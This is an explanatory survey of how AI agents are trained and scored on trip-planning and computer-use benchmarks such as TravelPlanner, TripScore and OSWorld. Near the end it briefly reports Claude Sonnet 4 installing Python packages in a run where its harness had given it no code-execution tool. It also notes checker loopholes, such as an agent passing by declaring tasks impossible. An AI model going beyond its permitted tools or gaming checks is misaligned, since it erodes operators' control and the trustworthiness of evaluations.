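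A language model can also judge the result. In TravelBench, Gemini-3-Flash gives marks from 1 to 5 for reasoning, use of information, presentation and, in conversations, interaction with the user. Cheng and colleagues convert the average mark *m* to a score of (*m* − 1)/4. They lower the score if a second check shows that the marks were too generous, and again in proportion to the share of malformed tool calls. An average mark of 4 gives a score of 0.75, which falls to 0.675 if one call in ten is malformed.

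The judge's marks differed from human marks by 0.52 points on average, while human markers differed from one another by 0.48. Judging the same runs again changed the overall scores by only about 0.01, so the judge is consistent, though it could still be making the same mistakes each time.

Dong and colleagues average the scores of three judge models from different companies. They chose the judges by comparing candidates' scores with human marks on 100 cases where an initial set of judges had disagreed most. Two of the three, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, are also tested in the benchmark. Averaging limits the effect of any favouritism in the scores but can't rule it out.

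### TripScore and the preferences of travel experts

Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), who work at the travel company Trip.com, based the scoring in *TripScore* on human choices. They began with more than 300,000 requests from a month of use. Of the users, 22.4% had ticked detailed preferences, 39.3% gave just a destination and a duration, and 38.3% wrote a request in their own words. The benchmark has a separate set of tasks for each of the two larger groups.

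Scoring starts with a feasibility gate. A plan with a format error, which includes inventing a hotel, gets −3. A well-formed plan that breaks a commonsense rule, such as visiting a closed museum, gets 0. A plan that passes both checks receives:

*R* = 2 + *w*₃ × (average quality) + *w*₄ × (average fit with preferences)

Both averages are weighted and run from 0 to 1. Quality covers seven features, including the pace of each day and whether nearby attractions fall on the same day. The whole formula has 13 adjustable weights.

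To set the weights, Qu and colleagues recruited 203 professional travel planners and showed them 1,468 pairs of plans that had passed the gate. Three experts judged each pair, choosing the first plan, the second or neither. The researchers then used a computer search to find the weights whose rankings best matched the majority's choices.

Pace and geographic grouping ended up with weights of 0.7, while famous landmarks got 0.1. The weight on preferences, *w*₄, was 1.4 for requests in the user's own words but only 0.1 for the minimal requests. The lower weight is plausible because Qu and colleagues had themselves added the preferences to the minimal requests from a fixed list. With *w*₃ at 1, a plan with 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for preferences scores 3.5 if the request is in the user's own words and 2.85 if it is minimal.

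TripScore chose the same plan as the expert majority in 60.29% of the pairs with a clear winner (95% confidence interval: 53% to 67%), compared with 50% expected by chance. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best model judge, agreed with the experts 60.09% of the time when shown both plans and asked to choose. TripScore's learned formula is about as accurate, but it scores each plan separately, which makes it easier to use in training.

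### What "82% of the human ceiling" means

The experts often disagreed with each other. Any two of them gave the same answer 71.69% of the time, and all three agreed on 59.00% of pairs. Qu and colleagues used this to estimate how accurate a single expert is. They assumed that every pair has one correct answer among the three options, that each expert finds it with probability *r*, and that mistakes are split evenly between the other two options. Two experts then agree if both are right or both make the same mistake:

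0.7169 = *r*² + (1 − *r*)²/2

This gives *r* ≈ 0.839, which is the human ceiling. Applying the same correction for expert error to TripScore's 60.29% gives an estimated accuracy of 68.9%. Dividing 68.9 by 83.9 gives the reported 82.1%, which is a ratio of two estimated accuracies, not the rate at which TripScore agrees with experts.

The correction is also too generous. It treats the 60.29% as agreement with one expert, but Qu and colleagues measured agreement with the majority of three experts, which is right more often. Under their own assumptions, allowing for this lowers TripScore's accuracy to about 62%, or 74% of the ceiling. The assumption of a single correct answer is also doubtful, because one expert may like slow mornings and another full days without either being wrong.

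Agreement at this level can support comparisons between systems over many plans, where random errors largely cancel out. Qu and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5.4 with the small open-weight model Qwen3-14B and three versions of it that were fine-tuned (trained further) for this task. On the minimal requests, experts preferred GPT-5.4's plan 70.1% of the time when compared with the original Qwen model's, but only 47.7% of the time when compared with the best fine-tuned version's. TripScore ranked the four Qwen versions in the same order as the experts did.

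The score is a weak basis for choosing between two itineraries for a particular traveller, since it ranks the experts' less preferred plan higher about two times in five. Averaging also can't remove a consistent bias, such as one towards busy days. The experts were professionals who plan trips for clients, so their choices may differ from travellers' own.

### A fine-tuned open model in use

Trip.com has since replaced the closed model in its planning service with the best-trained version of Qwen3-14B. Before the switch, it ran both models with real users. Users accepted 16.1% of the 113,783 itineraries from the fine-tuned model and 7.35% of the 425,784 from the closed one. Among itineraries that met the user's stated constraints, the acceptance rates were 32.6% for the fine-tuned model and 18.9% for the closed one.

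This is stronger evidence of usefulness than agreement with experts, because it comes from people planning their own trips. But Qu and colleagues don't name the closed model, so the result can't show that a 14-billion-parameter model beats the best closed ones. A difference in speed between the models could also have affected how many plans users accepted. Even with the new model, users turned down about five plans in six.

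### Where the rankings agree and clash

| Benchmark and measure | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WorldTravel*, all timing constraints met (text) | GPT-5.2, 32.7% | DeepSeek-V3.2, 14.0% | 14.0% |
| TRIP-Bench (Shen and colleagues), strict | GPT-5.2, 18.5% | DeepSeek-V3.2, 10.5% | 10.5% |
| TREK (Qi and colleagues), solvable tasks | GPT-5.6, 46.2% | Kimi-K2.5, 17.1% | 4.9% |
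| LifePlanner (Dong and colleagues), hardest trips | GPT-5.4, 28.6% | GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, 25.7% | Not tested |
| TravelBench (Cheng and colleagues), conversations | GPT-5.1, 71.3 points | DeepSeek-V3.2, 82.8 points | 82.8 points |
| TripScore (Qu and colleagues), own-words requests, no fine-tuning or search | GPT-5.4, reward 1.81 | DeepSeek-V3.2, reward 1.44 | 1.44 |

An OpenAI model leads every test in the table that requires an entirely correct plan. The best open-weight model scores between about a third and three fifths as high, except on LifePlanner, where the two are one task apart. LifePlanner tested newer open-weight models than most of the other benchmarks did, which may explain the narrower gap, but its 35 tasks are too few to confirm this. None of the six benchmarks tested Kimi K3.

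DeepSeek-V3.2's rank varies most between benchmarks. It came second on TRIP-Bench but tenth of 15 on TREK, and produced almost no fully correct travel plans on DeepPlanning. On TREK, it met all the traveller's needs in 30.2% of tasks, close to the best open models, but only 14.1% of its plans had a workable schedule. TREK also limits agents to 15 tool calls (some calls are exempt), while some TRIP-Bench tasks require ten times as many.

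Test settings may also affect scores. Turning on DeepSeek's reasoning mode raised its strict TRIP-Bench score from 2.3% to 10.5%. DeepSeek also simulated the user in that benchmark, which could have made the user's messages easier for it to follow. TravelBench's judge gives partial credit, so a model can score high there even if its plans would fail a strict test.

The same method can also perform very differently across benchmarks. ChinaTravel's neuro-symbolic approach far outperformed language models alone on ChinaTravel's own requests. But when Qu and colleagues adapted it to Trip.com requests written in users' own words, only 1.8% of its plans passed the format check, compared with 89.4% when GPT-5.4 wrote the plan directly. They attribute the failures to the method treating vague wishes as hard constraints, which can leave the search program with no plan to return.

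## Experiments on making agents better planners

Benchmark rankings compare models that differ in size, training data and much else, so they can't show why one model plans better than another. Most controlled experiments on trip planning use TravelPlanner because its database runs on a local computer, so an agent in training can search it any number of times for free.

### From imitation to trial and error

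In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They call their three-stage procedure STAR, for synthesis, training and reinforcement.

TravelPlanner has only 45 training requests, so the researchers synthesised more than 10,000. They drew cities, dates and constraints at random, checked that the database contained a solution, and had two open models write the request in ordinary English. The new requests were about as hard as the originals. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solved 21.9% of a sample of them and 21.1% of TravelPlanner's validation set.

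In the next stage, DeepSeek attempted 5,000 of the requests, and Wu and colleagues kept the 1,198 runs that followed the required format and ended in an entirely correct plan. They then trained the small models to imitate these runs, which averaged about nine tool calls each.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at 1,000 further requests and a program scores them. The learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each request eight times and compares the attempts with one another:

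advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six somewhat less likely. If all eight attempts fail and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

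This is why the choice of reward might matter. Wu and colleagues compared four:

- The sparse reward is 1 for an entirely correct plan and 0 for anything else.
- The semi-sparse reward gives a point for meeting all the commonsense constraints, another for meeting all the hard constraints, and a third for meeting both.
- The dense reward also gives credit for the share of constraints met.
- The staged reward starts out dense, becomes semi-sparse and ends up sparse.

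A plan that meets every hard constraint and seven of the eight commonsense ones scores 2.875 under the dense reward, 1 under the semi-sparse reward and 0 under the sparse one. A much worse plan that meets half the constraints of each kind scores 1 under the dense reward and 0 under the other two, so only the sparse reward gives both plans the same score.

The table shows the percentage of TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests for which each model produced an entirely correct plan.

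| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Imitation only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Imitation, then dense reward | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Imitation, then semi-sparse reward | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Imitation, then sparse reward | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Imitation, then staged reward | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

Kimi-K2.5, a general model with about a trillion parameters, scored 11.8% on the same test, even though it could make more tool calls.

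Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need the staged reward, while the 7B model learns best from the dense one. The evidence for this is rather weak, because the staged reward beat the runner-up by only 1.1 points at 1.5B and 1.7 points at 3B, and the study gives a single figure for each setting. Repeated training runs can differ by far more. In *HiMAP-Travel*, Bui, Li and Liu (2026) trained a comparable 8B agent four times with different random seeds, and its success rate ranged from 32.5% to 50.4%. The dense reward's lead at 7B is larger, but it could also shrink on a second run. The jump from 19.7% to around 60% is much better supported, since it appeared under all four rewards.

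The difficulty of the training requests had a clearer effect. A 3B model trained only on hard requests reached 25.9%, compared with 49.9% for one trained on a mix of difficulties. This is probably because a weak model fails almost every attempt at a hard request, which leaves GRPO with few differences to learn from. Doubling the mix from 1,000 to 2,000 requests added less than a percentage point.

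Wu and colleagues also made tools fail at random during training, then tested the 3B models with working tools. Failure rates of up to 5% made little difference to the models' success rate, but a 10% failure rate clearly lowered it. Because the tools worked during testing, the experiment doesn't show how a trained agent copes when a flight search fails in use.

### Adding criticism and attention to constraints

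Two other training studies used TravelPlanner's easier mode, which supplies the relevant records. A reward alone indicates that a plan failed but not why, so *FBOS-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a rule-based program to write out what was wrong with each attempt. The model then tried again, given this criticism, and was trained both to use the criticism and to produce the improved plan without it.

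Most of the gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Using GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, raised the open-weight Qwen3-14B's score from 2.9% to 84.2%, and adding written feedback raised it to 87.4%. Both trained scores are somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues used the 1,000 test requests to track progress during training and reported the highest scores.

*CARL* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targets a different weakness, models' tendency to overlook constraints. A model that ignores "no flights" would write much the same plan if those words were missing. CARL therefore deletes the constraints from the request, measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes, and gives the model a small extra reward when the change is larger. A separate reward for valid plans trains the model to meet the constraints as well as react to them. After training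 on only 45 requests, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 2.2% to 45.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 56.1% with CARL.

### Handing the constraints to a solver

A language model can also leave the search for a valid combination to conventional software. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model breaks the request into steps and turns each step into code. The code passes the constraints to Z3, a solver that finds values satisfying all of them or proves that none exist.

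The earlier Denver trip makes a small example. The two travellers have $900 and can fly out for $130 each, or $70 each at dawn. Their return flights cost $300 in total, and so does the hotel. Suppose they also want at least $150 for meals. If *f* is the outbound fare and *m* the money for meals, the solver receives:

- *f* = 70 or *f* = 130
- *m* ≥ 150
- 2*f* + 300 + 300 + *m* ≤ 900

With the $130 flight, the trip costs at least $1,010, so the solver rules that flight out. With the dawn flight, the trip costs $890, and the solver returns *f* = 70 and *m* = 150.

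Now suppose the travellers refuse to leave at dawn, which removes *f* = 70 and leaves no solution. The solver reports that the budget, the meal money and the ban on dawn flights conflict. The language model can then suggest raising the budget to $1,010, accepting the early flight, or cutting the meal money to $40. Hao and colleagues tested this kind of repair on two sets of impossible requests and made 81.6% of one set and 91.7% of the other solvable.

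On TravelPlanner's ordinary requests, the method reached 93.3% on the validation set and 93.9% on the test set. At the time, OpenAI's o1-preview reached 10% on its own. However, the solver guarantees only that a plan meets the constraints it receives. If the language model leaves out the travellers' ban on dawn flights, the solver can return a verified plan that includes one.

Such translation errors do occur. When Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the method for *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, it produced a plan for 90% of requests and a correct plan for 85%. About one plan in eighteen therefore broke a rule, presumably because the code had lost or garbled that rule. The pass rate also depends on the model, falling from 93.3% to 66.7% when Mistral-Large replaces GPT-4, according to Qi and colleagues. They report that the method takes an average of 245 seconds per request,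 compared with 10 for their own trained model.

### Checking plans instead of constructing them

In an approach called LLM-Modulo, a language model writes plans and an outside checker rejects those with mistakes. The approach comes from the position paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applied it to TravelPlanner by turning the benchmark's constraints into separate checking programs, called critics.

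Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested this method on more models. The language model writes a plan, one critic checks the format, and others check the constraints. If any check fails, the model receives all the errors together and tries again, for up to ten rounds. When the models were given the records, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 4.4% to 25.0% and GPT-4o's from 8.3% to 23.9%.

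The critics are TravelPlanner's own scoring code, so every plan that passes them is correct by the benchmark's standards. Travellers benefit because the system never presents a plan with a known error, but in these tests it presented no plan about three times in four.

A checker can only choose among the plans that the model proposes. According to the position paper, success on a classic block-stacking puzzle reached 82% within 15 rounds, but only about 10% when the puzzle was disguised. Better proposals help a great deal. Hao and colleagues cite a 65% pass rate on TravelPlanner for LLM-Modulo with o1-preview, compared with 20% for the older GPT-4-Turbo.

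### Splitting the trip among several agents

HiMAP-Travel, the system built by Bui and colleagues, divides a trip by day. A coordinator gives each day a city and a suggested share of the budget. Separate planners then fill in the days, up to three at a time, each seeing only its own search results. All the planners are the same small model with different instructions.

Without coordination, the planner for one day could spend money meant for another. A shared ledger therefore records the money spent, the places used and the means of transport between cities. It rejects any choice that would exceed the budget, repeat a restaurant or attraction, or mix incompatible transport. If a planner can't fit its day within the limits, it reports the shortfall and the coordinator divides the trip again.

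Bui and colleagues compared this with a single agent that plans the days in order. Both used the same Qwen3-8B model, search tools and training method. Over four training runs, HiMAP-Travel averaged 52.65% on the test set and the single agent averaged 43.98%. HiMAP-Travel's scores also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.48 points compared with 7.18. On seven-day trips, HiMAP-Travel took 72 seconds and the single agent took 190.

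The experiment doesn't establish that splitting the trip caused the gain, because only HiMAP-Travel had the ledger. Without it, HiMAP-Travel's score on the validation set fell from 52.8% to 43.2%, slightly below the single agent's 45.6%. The ledger wasn't enough either, since removing the coordinator lowered the score to 39.8%. The experiment lacked the obvious comparison, a single agent with a ledger, which might have closed much of the gap.

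Bui and colleagues attribute the single agent's failures to "constraint drift", in which the model attends less to the budget as search results accumulate. On five-day trips, the single agent's budget compliance fell from 98% on the first day to 42% on the last, while HiMAP-Travel's was still 91% on the last day. Drift may explain part of the decline, but spending also adds up, so an agent that spends slightly too much every day will usually go over budget late in the trip, however closely it attends to the instructions.

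*ATLAS* (2025) divides the work by role, with one agent managing the constraints while others search, plan and revise. With Google's closed Gemini-2.5-Pro, it solved 55.0% of the hard requests in the validation set, compared with 21.7% for the same model in an ordinary loop. Its lead was smaller on the easy requests, at 43.3% to 35.0%. It scored 44.4% on the whole validation set and 35.0% on the test set.

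Behavior Forest, from Yuan and colleagues, uses separate decision trees for transport, accommodation, food and attractions, and a language model makes the choices within each tree. A global check adds up the costs, reruns the trees if the total is too high, and records failed combinations so that they aren't repeated. Behavior Forest solved 91.7% of the validation requests when it had to search for its own information. Yuan and colleagues report no test-set score, which would be useful because ATLAS scored lower on the test set than on validation.

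The pass rates below come from different versions of the test, so they don't form a ranking.

| Approach | Model | Information | Requests | Correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver (Hao and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Agent searches | Validation | 93.3% |
| Checker (Gundawar and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Supplied | Validation | 25.0% |
| Cooperating agents (*ATLAS*) | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Agent searches | Test | 35.0% |
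| Cooperating agents (Bui and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B, trained | Agent searches | Test | 52.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (Wu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Agent searches | Test | 62.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (*CARL*) | Qwen3-8B, trained | Supplied | Validation | 56.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (*FBOS-RL*) | Qwen3-14B, trained | Supplied | Test, peak score | 87.4% |

Even without further training, a model's score depends heavily on the set-up. When supplied with the records, DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.2% in the CARL study and 40% in the FBOS-RL study.

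### Better planning or a closer fit to the benchmark

Most of these methods use the same rules they are later scored on. Reinforcement learning gets its rewards from the benchmark's checks, LLM-Modulo runs those checks while planning, and HiMAP-Travel's ledger enforces several of the rules directly. A small model that beats Kimi-K2.5 may therefore have learned either to plan or only to satisfy TravelPlanner's rules.

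The two kinds of constraint help to separate these possibilities. The eight commonsense rules are the same in every request, so a model can learn them once, whereas the hard constraints change from one traveller to the next. After training with the dense reward, Wu and colleagues' smallest model (1.5B) met all the commonsense rules in 71.6% of its plans but all the hard constraints in only 33.4%. It had therefore learned the fixed rules well, but it met travellers' hard constraints barely more often than the program that always picks the cheapest option (31.8%).

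The 7B model met all the hard constraints in 66.5% of its plans, about twice as often. Memorising fixed rules can't explain that, because the test requests were new, with varying budgets and preferences. The larger model got better at making choices that fit together, at least within TravelPlanner.

Little of this skill seems to transfer when the rules change. Qi and colleagues took the Qwen3-8B model that had scored 56.1% on TravelPlanner and tested it on three-day trips in TripCraft, a travel benchmark that adds public transport schedules and event availability. It produced a correct plan for 1.1% of requests, compared with 0.2% for the version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0% for the untrained model.

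CARL's training raised the share of TripCraft plans that met every hard constraint from 14.8% to 25.7%, so some ability to follow a traveller's wishes did carry over. The plans also met 94.8% of the individual commonsense constraints, but only 2.9% of plans met them all, as one would expect from a model that had not been trained on TripCraft's additional rules. A short round of training on those rules might fix much of this, but it would have to be repeated for every new set of rules.

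Wu and colleagues also tested their 7B models outside travel, on seven sets of factual questions with a Wikipedia search as the only tool. Average accuracy rose from 18.1% before training to 41.9% after training to imitate a much larger model. Reinforcement learning with the dense reward, which had worked best for travel, then lowered accuracy to 36.7%, while the semi-sparse reward raised it slightly to 42.9%. Wu and colleagues interpret the drop as overfitting to TravelPlanner. Almost all the improvement came from imitation, and the questions test searching more than planning.

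Zhang and colleagues used GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to check whether training on TravelPlanner had weakened the models' general abilities. Qwen3-14B did no worse after the training, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 10.1 points. A general loss of ability is therefore unlikely, but GPQA-Diamond did not test whether either model could plan a trip under different rules.

Solvers have an advantage here because a new rule requires new code, not retraining. Hao and colleagues' system, given only travel examples in its instructions, found the best solution in an average of 89.0% of cases across four other kinds of problem, including task allocation and warehouse planning. But those problems had precise rules, and a related method nearly always failed on Trip.com requests in travellers' own words. There is better evidence that Behavior Forest can handle such requests. It solved 68.8%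 of those that people wrote for ChinaTravel, while the neuro-symbolic method solved 41.6% in the same tests.

A close fit to one set of rules can be fine. Trip.com's fine-tuned Qwen model, for example, only has to suit Trip.com's own users. But STAR's 62.8% doesn't measure planning in general. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested transfer only on question answering. Running their 7B model on DeepPlanning, where opening hours and a minute-by-minute schedule would be new to it, would test general planning much more directly.

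## Short computer tasks and the rise of open-weight scores

The trip-planning agents called search functions by name, so they never had to click anything. An agent that operates ordinary software has to find the right button on the screen, and researchers test this skill on its own and within complete tasks. In July 2025, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-72B finished 5.0% of the short desktop tasks in *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). By September 2026, developers had reported scores above 80% for at least four open-weight models.

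### Finding the right spot on a screenshot

A static grounding test gives the model one screenshot and one instruction, such as "click the bold button". The model answers with coordinates, which are correct if they fall inside the target. Nothing on the screen changes, so the test needs no working computer. ScreenSpot-Pro uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software, where the targets are tiny. OpenCUA-72B found 92.9% of the targets in the easier ScreenSpot-v2 but only 60.8% in ScreenSpot-Pro. OSWorld-G takes its single steps from OSWorld's tasks and from agents' attempts at them.

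These tests measure clicking separately from planning, because the instruction already names the thing to press. A low score therefore indicates a weakness in clicking. The tests don't show whether a high-scoring model can also work out what to press, notice that the wrong window has opened, or stop when the work is done.

A model that hits more on-screen targets than another can still finish fewer tasks. Nex-AGI's model card *Nex-N2.5-Pro* lists both scores for several models. The small model Nex-N2.5-mini hits 82.9% of the targets in OSWorld-G, compared with 76.8% for Claude Opus 5, but finishes only 71.2% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 83.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision hits only 59.4% of the OSWorld-G targets but finishes 76.7% of the tasks.

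The median OSWorld task needs six actions. If each were an independent click with Nex-N2.5-Pro's OSWorld-G accuracy of 87.4%, all six would land about 45% of the time (0.874^6 ≈ 0.45), but the model finishes 82.2% of the tasks. Much of the difference is probably because an agent on a working computer can see that a click has missed and try again, and can often use the keyboard instead.

The similar names also cause mistakes. Steel.dev, which collects published scores, at one point listed 66.7% as the OSWorld result for Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct. That was the model's OSWorld-G score, and it had finished only 31.6% of the tasks in OSWorld.

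### How OSWorld sets and checks a task

OSWorld runs its 369 tasks on a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software that researchers can return to a saved state. In one task, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click on and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The test proceeds as follows:

1. The environment restores the machine and follows the task's configuration file, which opens the spreadsheet at 260% zoom.
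2. The agent receives the request and a screenshot or accessibility tree.
3. The agent writes a short piece of Python code that moves the mouse or presses keys, for instance to click on the zoom bar. The environment runs the code and returns a new screenshot.
4. The agent keeps going until it declares the task finished or uses up its step budget.
5. The environment collects the files or settings it needs, and the checker tests whether the zoom level is now lower than at the start.

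The checker accepts any method of zooming out, whether the agent clicks the zoom bar, opens a menu or uses a keyboard shortcut. It also accepts any amount of zooming out, so an unreadable 10% zoom would pass, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out.

About 8% of the tasks ask for something the software can't do, and the agent passes these tasks by saying so. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore score about 8%, more than Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored in July 2025.

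### What the tasks measure

In one typical six-action task, the agent has to make the background of an image green in GIMP, a free image editor, without changing the object. Only about 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. In one of the longest, the agent takes 104 actions to mark multiple-choice exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet. About a third of the tasks involve more than one program. All the tasks run on the Ubuntu version of Linux, mostly with free software such as LibreOffice, although far more people use Windows and Microsoft Office.

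Many OSWorld tasks need little or no clicking. One reviewer at Epoch AI went through every task, and a second checked a sample. They found that about 15% require only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, commands and Python scripts can replace much of the intended clicking. For example, one task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet block with the value above it. A person would do this by hand or with a spreadsheet function, but an agent can do it with a few lines of code. A higher OSWorld score may therefore come partly from better programming.

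Interpreting the request can be harder than carrying it out. In one task, the agent is told to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides several boxes form a single group. The two reviewers disagreed about whether the request had a reasonable interpretation. To pass, the agent must align the text in the top box of each group. Users do write requests like this, so guessing well is useful, but it is a different skill from using presentation software.

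About a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend, and the checker tests for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code. If TripAdvisor rearranges the page, the task becomes impossible even though the benchmark hasn't changed.

### The human baseline and the 2025 revision

College students completed 72.36% of the original tasks, while the best model at the benchmark's launch in 2024 completed 12.24%. The students took a median of two minutes per task, though a significant number of attempts lasted about 15 minutes. Epoch AI suspects that much of the extra time went into learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP.

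The original paper doesn't analyse why the students failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Ambiguous requests, weak motivation and broken tasks could all have contributed. The 72% is therefore a fair estimate of how students did with software they may never have used, but not of what an experienced office worker can do.

In July 2025, the OSWorld team released a revision called OSWorld-Verified. It changed most of the instructions and checkers, fixed problems users had reported, and let users run the whole test in under an hour on rented computers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and ByteDance, whose models appear in the rankings, were among the organisations that gave feedback or helped with the fixes. The human baseline predates the revision, and people might do better on the repaired tasks.

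The revision also introduced an official leaderboard with more consistent settings. Developers can have the OSWorld team run their agent, or they can submit records of their own runs if the team trusts their institution. The team has kept changing the tasks, and by the time of Epoch AI's review it had altered about another 10% of the instructions. If a repair makes an impossible task possible, later models gain points without being any better.

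### Phones and websites

AndroidWorld tests agents on an emulated Android phone. WebArena uses copies of websites that the researchers host themselves, so changes to a live site's layout don't affect the tests. According to the comparison on OSWorld's site, WebArena's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates, so many are variations on the same request. WebArena has five checking functions, compared with OSWorld's 134.

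Scores on AndroidWorld and WebArena have risen along with those on OSWorld. Qwen reports that its open-weight Qwen3.8-27B scored 81.9% on AndroidWorld, up from 70.3% for Qwen3.6-27B, released four months earlier. On WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, the score rose from 48.8% to 64.8%.

Agents still seem to do worse on websites than on desktop programs. Kimi K3 has the highest WebArena-Verified score in Nex-AGI's table, at 71.6%, just ahead of the closed GPT-5.6 Sol at 69.7%. Both models score above 83% on OSWorld-Verified. But the benchmarks contain different tasks, so the gap may be due as much to those tasks as to websites in general.

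### The climb on the official leaderboard

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results up to 7 August 2026. In every row below, the agent was limited to 100 steps, with no accessibility tree, no separate coding actions and no choice among several attempts.

| Date | Model | Weights | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Open | 5.0% |
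| July 2025 | OpenCUA-32B | Open | 34.8% |
| October 2025 | OpenCUA-72B | Open | 45.0% |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Open, modified MIT licence | 63.3% |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Open, modified MIT licence | 73.1% |
| June 2026 | MiniMax M3 | Open, custom licence | 75.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 86.0% |

The best open score in the table rose by about 40 points in less than a year, from OpenCUA-32B to MiniMax M3. Changes to the tasks can't explain most of that rise. Even if every instruction changed before Epoch AI's review had turned an impossible task into a solved one, this would account for only about 10 points. OpenCUA is a specialised computer-use model, whereas the Kimi and MiniMax models are general ones that can also write code and hold a conversation.

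Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had reached 62.9% in October 2025 under the same settings. Claude Fable 5 later put closed models back in the lead, almost 11 points ahead of MiniMax M3. In the official results, then, open models caught up with closed models that were a few months old and fell behind again when newer ones were tested.

The leaderboard also includes Holo3-35B-A3B, a specialised model from H Company, which averaged 80.4% over two runs in April 2026, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Most other rows come from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

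The licences in the table are fairly permissive, but not all of them are standard. Steel.dev lists a modified MIT licence for Kimi K2.5, and daily.dev reports one for K2.6. For the earlier Kimi K2, Willison quotes a change by Moonshot AI that required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The licences for the newer Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 require more of large businesses than displaying the name.

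### When two rows measure different things

Outside this selection, the leaderboard mixes several kinds of test. Step budgets alone can change a score considerably, as Yutori's copy shows for models that ran with three different budgets:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
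| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |

OpenCUA-72B trails Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about four points with 15 steps and by 18 with 100. A small budget hides much of the difference because even a perfect agent taking one action per step would run out of steps on some of the longer tasks. A larger budget gives an agent time to notice and fix mistakes, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 evidently did more often. Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower with 100 steps than with 50, but each figure comes from one run, so the drop is probably due to chance.

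Raising the step limit beyond 100 may bring little benefit. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model, scored 80.7% on the official leaderboard with a limit of 100 steps. LLM Reference's *OSWorld-Verified*, a collection of published scores, lists Meta's own result as 80.8% with a limit of 200.

Some agents can both click and run code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% with mouse and keyboard alone, and 81.5% inside a system from the company Pointer that adds coding actions. The highest score on the leaderboard, 90.2% from Intelligence Indeed, also comes from a system with coding actions. Nearly half the tasks offer a shortcut through a terminal or script, so being able to run code is a large advantage. Using code is legitimate, because a user who wants a spreadsheet filled in has no reason to care how the agent does it. But comparing a coding agent with a clicking agent can't show which one handles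 a GUI better. The distinction is also imperfect, since Epoch AI found Claude Sonnet 4 installing Python packages for spreadsheets in a run where its harness had given it no tool for running code.

An agent may also get several attempts. Simular's Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% over ten runs. When it made ten attempts at each task and submitted the one it judged best, it scored 69.9%. If the attempts were independent and the agent always recognised a success, it would pass almost every task, since 1 − 0.374^10 ≈ 0.9999. The actual gain was 7.3 points, so the agent either failed the same tasks repeatedly or often chose the wrong attempt.

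Choosing the best of ten runs raises an agent's score, while averaging over five or ten runs only makes the score more precise. Choosing the best run requires ten identical copies of the computer, which a user whose agent is working on their only laptop usually can't provide.

The harness can matter just as much. *StateAct* describes one that prioritizes the state of the running program over the picture on the screen. It raised an internal 31-billion-parameter model's score from 66.9% to 81.1% on OSWorld-Verified, from 68.1% to 84.1% on AndroidWorld, and from 40.9% to only 51.2% on WindowsAgentArena, a similar test for Windows. The effect was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rose from its official score of 72.1% to 78.5% in Anthropic's revised harness. The revision changed the tool for zooming in on the screen and the limit on how much the model can write per turn.

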